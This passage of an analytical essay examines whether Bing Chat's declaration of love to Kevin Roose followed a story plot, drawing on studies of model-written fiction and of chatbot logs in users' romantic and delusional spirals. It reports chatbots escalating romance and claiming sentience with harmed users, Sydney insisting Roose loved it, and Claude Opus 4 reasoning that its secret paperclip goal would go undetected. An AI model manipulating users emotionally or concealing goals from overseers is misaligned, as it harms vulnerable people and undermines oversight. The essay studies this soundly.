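The reply about science fiction counts slightly against the view that the chatbot was following a plot. A machine in love with a human is a science fiction plot, and Roose had given the chatbot a clear opening to mention one.

Roose may be partly responsible for the lack of events, since it is hard to build a story with someone who keeps changing the subject. These replies could also be a single scene, because a rejected declaration of love can easily fill one. But the chatbot had moved the conversation forward earlier, when it made up a reason for its trainers' false names in turn 35 and offered Roose a secret in turn 42. So the run-up to the declaration looks somewhat like a plot, while the fourteen replies after it look much more like an effort to keep up a tone.

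### The rake and the relapse

When Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him shopping advice. This is a problem for the view that it was only keeping up a romantic tone. If it could make any subject romantic, it could have said that it wanted to rake leaves with Roose, just as it had said it wanted to watch films with him.

Unlike his earlier attempts, such as the question about programming languages, this request named another mode, set a practical task, and led to a web search that put new text into the model's context. Two other messages would have helped to show which of these differences mattered. Roose could have asked which rake to buy without mentioning search mode, or asked the chatbot to switch to search mode and name its favourite film. A plain answer to the second would suggest that naming the mode was enough.

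Addressing the chatbot as a tool interrupted the cycle. Roine and colleagues write that this finally broke it, but the chatbot was talking about love again two replies later. Their explanation does account for the return, because Roose was again addressing a character with wishes of its own. In turn 60 he thanked "Sydney" by name, and in turn 61 he wrote that he had the feeling it wanted to talk about something else.

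The last reply could be a new stage in a plot, in which a rejected lover comes to terms with the rejection. The chatbot accepted that Roose might not want to talk to it any more, and its wish to be loved by him implies that he did not love it, although it had insisted in turns 54 and 55 that he did. But it also said it wanted to be his friend "and maybe more", which is odd seventeen turns after declaring its love. The reply moves from enjoying his company to friendship and then to love, much as the conversation had done between turns 42 and 44. This seems more like the same mood starting again than a new stage. The gentler manner may have carried over from the two polite replies before it.

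### What models write when asked for a love story

The model could probably have produced a plot, judging by an experiment from the following month. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two story openings in which a human creates an artificial human. In one, the creator falls in love with it, and in the other, another person does. The models wrote 80 continuations. In 2019, before such models were available to the public, 250 American crowdworkers had continued the same openings.

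Nearly all of GPT-4's stories followed the same plot. They introduced a brilliant inventor and an artificial human, described their relationship, raised ethical doubts, added a twist and ended with a moral, often that "love knows no boundaries". In one story, an inventor refuses to hand over her technology, so a stranger threatens to expose her relationship with her creation, and the couple defeat his organisation. The human writers' stories covered a wider range of themes, including loneliness, grief and violence. When Beguš tried Meta's Llama 3 in May 2024, its stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

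So a close relative of Bing's model could write a complete plot about love between humans and machines, but hardly any of that plot appeared in the conversation with Roose. The comparison is inexact, because a model writing a story alone controls every character, while Roose could refuse to play his part, and because the public GPT-4 had been through different post-training from Bing's model.

The paperclip example from Marks and colleagues suggests how a model might use one element of a story without following the rest of the plot. After naming paperclips as its secret goal, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that nobody would detect the goal unless it mentioned it. It then gave an ordinary, helpful answer instead of continuing with a story about an AI takeover. Bing Chat's declaration of love could likewise have answered Roose's request for a secret without committing the model to the full plot of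 a robot romance.

Larger studies of model-written fiction also find familiar material in rather simple plots. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) derived writing prompts from 10,272 short stories by human authors and had five models write a story from each prompt. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. A classifier that used the answers about narrative choices, but not those about style, scored 93.2% at telling human from AI stories, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The AI stories tended to have tidy, single-track plots, and events in Claude's stories escalated especially little.

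*Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements in one model's stories kept recurring, even in stories by a different model, while those in human-written stories rarely did. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that models writing Chinese fiction rigidly reproduced conventional templates but often linked the events only weakly. Something similar happened with Roose's spouse, who appeared as a standard obstacle and then had no effect on anything. Sydney's emotions were less typical. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), generated stories tend to be structurally flat, cheerful and calm, but Sydney did not stay cheerful or calm for long.

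The kind of story a model writes most often need not be common in the text it learned from, so the many machines in love in fiction may not explain why Bing Chat declared its love. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions, and 88.3% of the results contained at least one of 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, and "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Fewer than 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words, and the words were rarer still in the text from its earlier training.

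Models don't always reuse the same plot. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that AI-generated stories were more varied within a genre than human ones. Among the three target genres, the most varied AI stories came from complex prompts that included individual biographies. By turn 44, Bing Chat's context was far more detailed than a bare request for a story, so a stock plot is less likely than the lighthouse study alone would suggest.

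### Romance in real chat logs

All of those models were writing fiction on request, so chat logs from people who became attached to chatbots are closer to Roose's situation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users' chatbot conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 19 users reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, including romantic interest from the user and from the chatbot. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time.

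After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The chatbot also became more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people enjoying a long conversation may simply be more likely to become romantic.

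The chatbot mentioned love first and Roose never returned it, so the usual pattern in these logs, where a chatbot answers a user's affection, doesn't explain the declaration. That pattern fits turn 42 better, when Roose said he trusted and liked the chatbot and it said the same to him.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied how long such influences last, using a similar set of logs from 19 people. They looked at delusional statements, not romantic ones. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its effect fades with every turn:

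effect after k turns = β × 2^(−k/h)

Here β is the initial strength of the effect, and h is its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half. For a user's influence on the chatbot, β was 5.68 and the half-life was 0.46 turns. For the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, β was only 1.25, but the half-life was 2.52 turns. After two turns, a user's message keeps about 5% of its initial effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot's own message keeps about 58%. Because a chatbot in this state keeps producing such messages, their effects add up. Mehta and colleagues also measured users' influence on themselves and chatbots' influence on users. Chatbots' influence on themselves was, on average, the largest of the four.

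Nobody has shown that romantic talk works in the same way, but if it does, that would explain the end of Roose's conversation without assuming that the model was following a plot. A single message from him could have a strong effect for a turn or so, as the rake request did, while Sydney's earlier declarations still had some influence. Given the half-life above, a little under half the effect of the declaration in turn 58 would have remained at turn 61.

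These logs come from people who were talking to different models in different ways. To compare the models fairly, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave them the same conversations, using excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. For each user message, the model being tested received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another model scored the reply, which was not added to the conversation, so every tested model saw the same history.

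The test for romantic interest used 50 excerpts from six users. This table gives the share of replies that expressed it.

| Model | Replies with romantic interest |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 90.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% |

The figure for the original chatbots is high partly because the researchers picked excerpts that clearly showed the behaviour. The differences between the other models are more informative, because all of them received the same romance in their context but only some usually continued it. A romantic conversation therefore does not by itself make a romantic reply the most likely one, and much depends on the model and its training.

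The length of the conversation mattered too. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 earlier messages increased expressions of romance, friendship or a unique bond by about 6 percentage points. The researchers controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier messages already contained such expressions.

One result bears directly on whether a model treats such a chat as a story. A user told Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, that she wanted to travel the world telling people how the chatbot came to be. Nothing in her message presented the conversation as fiction, but the model's reasoning described it as an established "fictionalized romantic/poetic exchange" and set out a plan to keep up the persona. The model then called her "my love" and spoke of travelling with her.

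This excerpt is the clearest sign so far that a model can assign a romantic chat to a genre and answer accordingly. But it mentions only a kind of writing and a character, not what should happen next in the story, so it is better evidence for a tone or a role than for a plot. It is also a single example, and a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what determines its reply.

Two of OpenAI's models picked up the style of another romantic message but responded differently. GPT-5.4 Mini praised the writing and offered to continue it "in the same voice", while GPT-5.4 answered as the lover. When a different user wrote "I love you", the still smaller GPT-5.4 Nano replied "I love you too, baby", although there was no plot to continue.

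### How researchers could settle it

One approach would be to collect several hundred long chats, only some of them romantic, and have readers compare the chatbot's replies with scripts for romance, pursuit and control (in which one partner isolates the other and decides what they may do). The readers should not know what the researchers expect to find. Each script would need stages in a fixed order, because loose categories such as the elements of a romance novel can fit almost any emotional conversation.

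The coders could then try to put pairs of replies in their original order. If the chatbot was only keeping up a tone, they should be right about half the time, no better than guessing. They would need neutral summaries of the replies, because Sydney's style would reveal the order, with its chains of "because" beginning only in turn 53. The summaries should also leave out whatever Roose had just introduced, or the coders might credit the chatbot with progress that came from him. *StoryScope* already converts stories into structured summaries before comparing them, and much of that method could probably work for chats.

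Researchers could also look inside a model during the conversation. Marks and colleagues describe research that found internal signals for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy. When researchers artificially strengthened one of these signals, the model's assistant character showed the trait. Researchers could search in a similar way for signals that represent romance as a genre, and for others that represent particular stages of a story, such as a coming rejection. They would need a model whose internals they can access, since Bing's is unavailable.

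If the model is following a plot, signals for the next stage should appear before the user writes anything that calls for it. If it is only keeping up a tone, the romance signal should stay high while the stage signals show no order. The rake request would be an especially good place to check whether the romance signal vanishes during the shopping advice and returns when the user invites more conversation, or stays high throughout even though the reply is practical. Researchers could also suppress the signal just before the user asks about movies and see whether the model simply recommends one.
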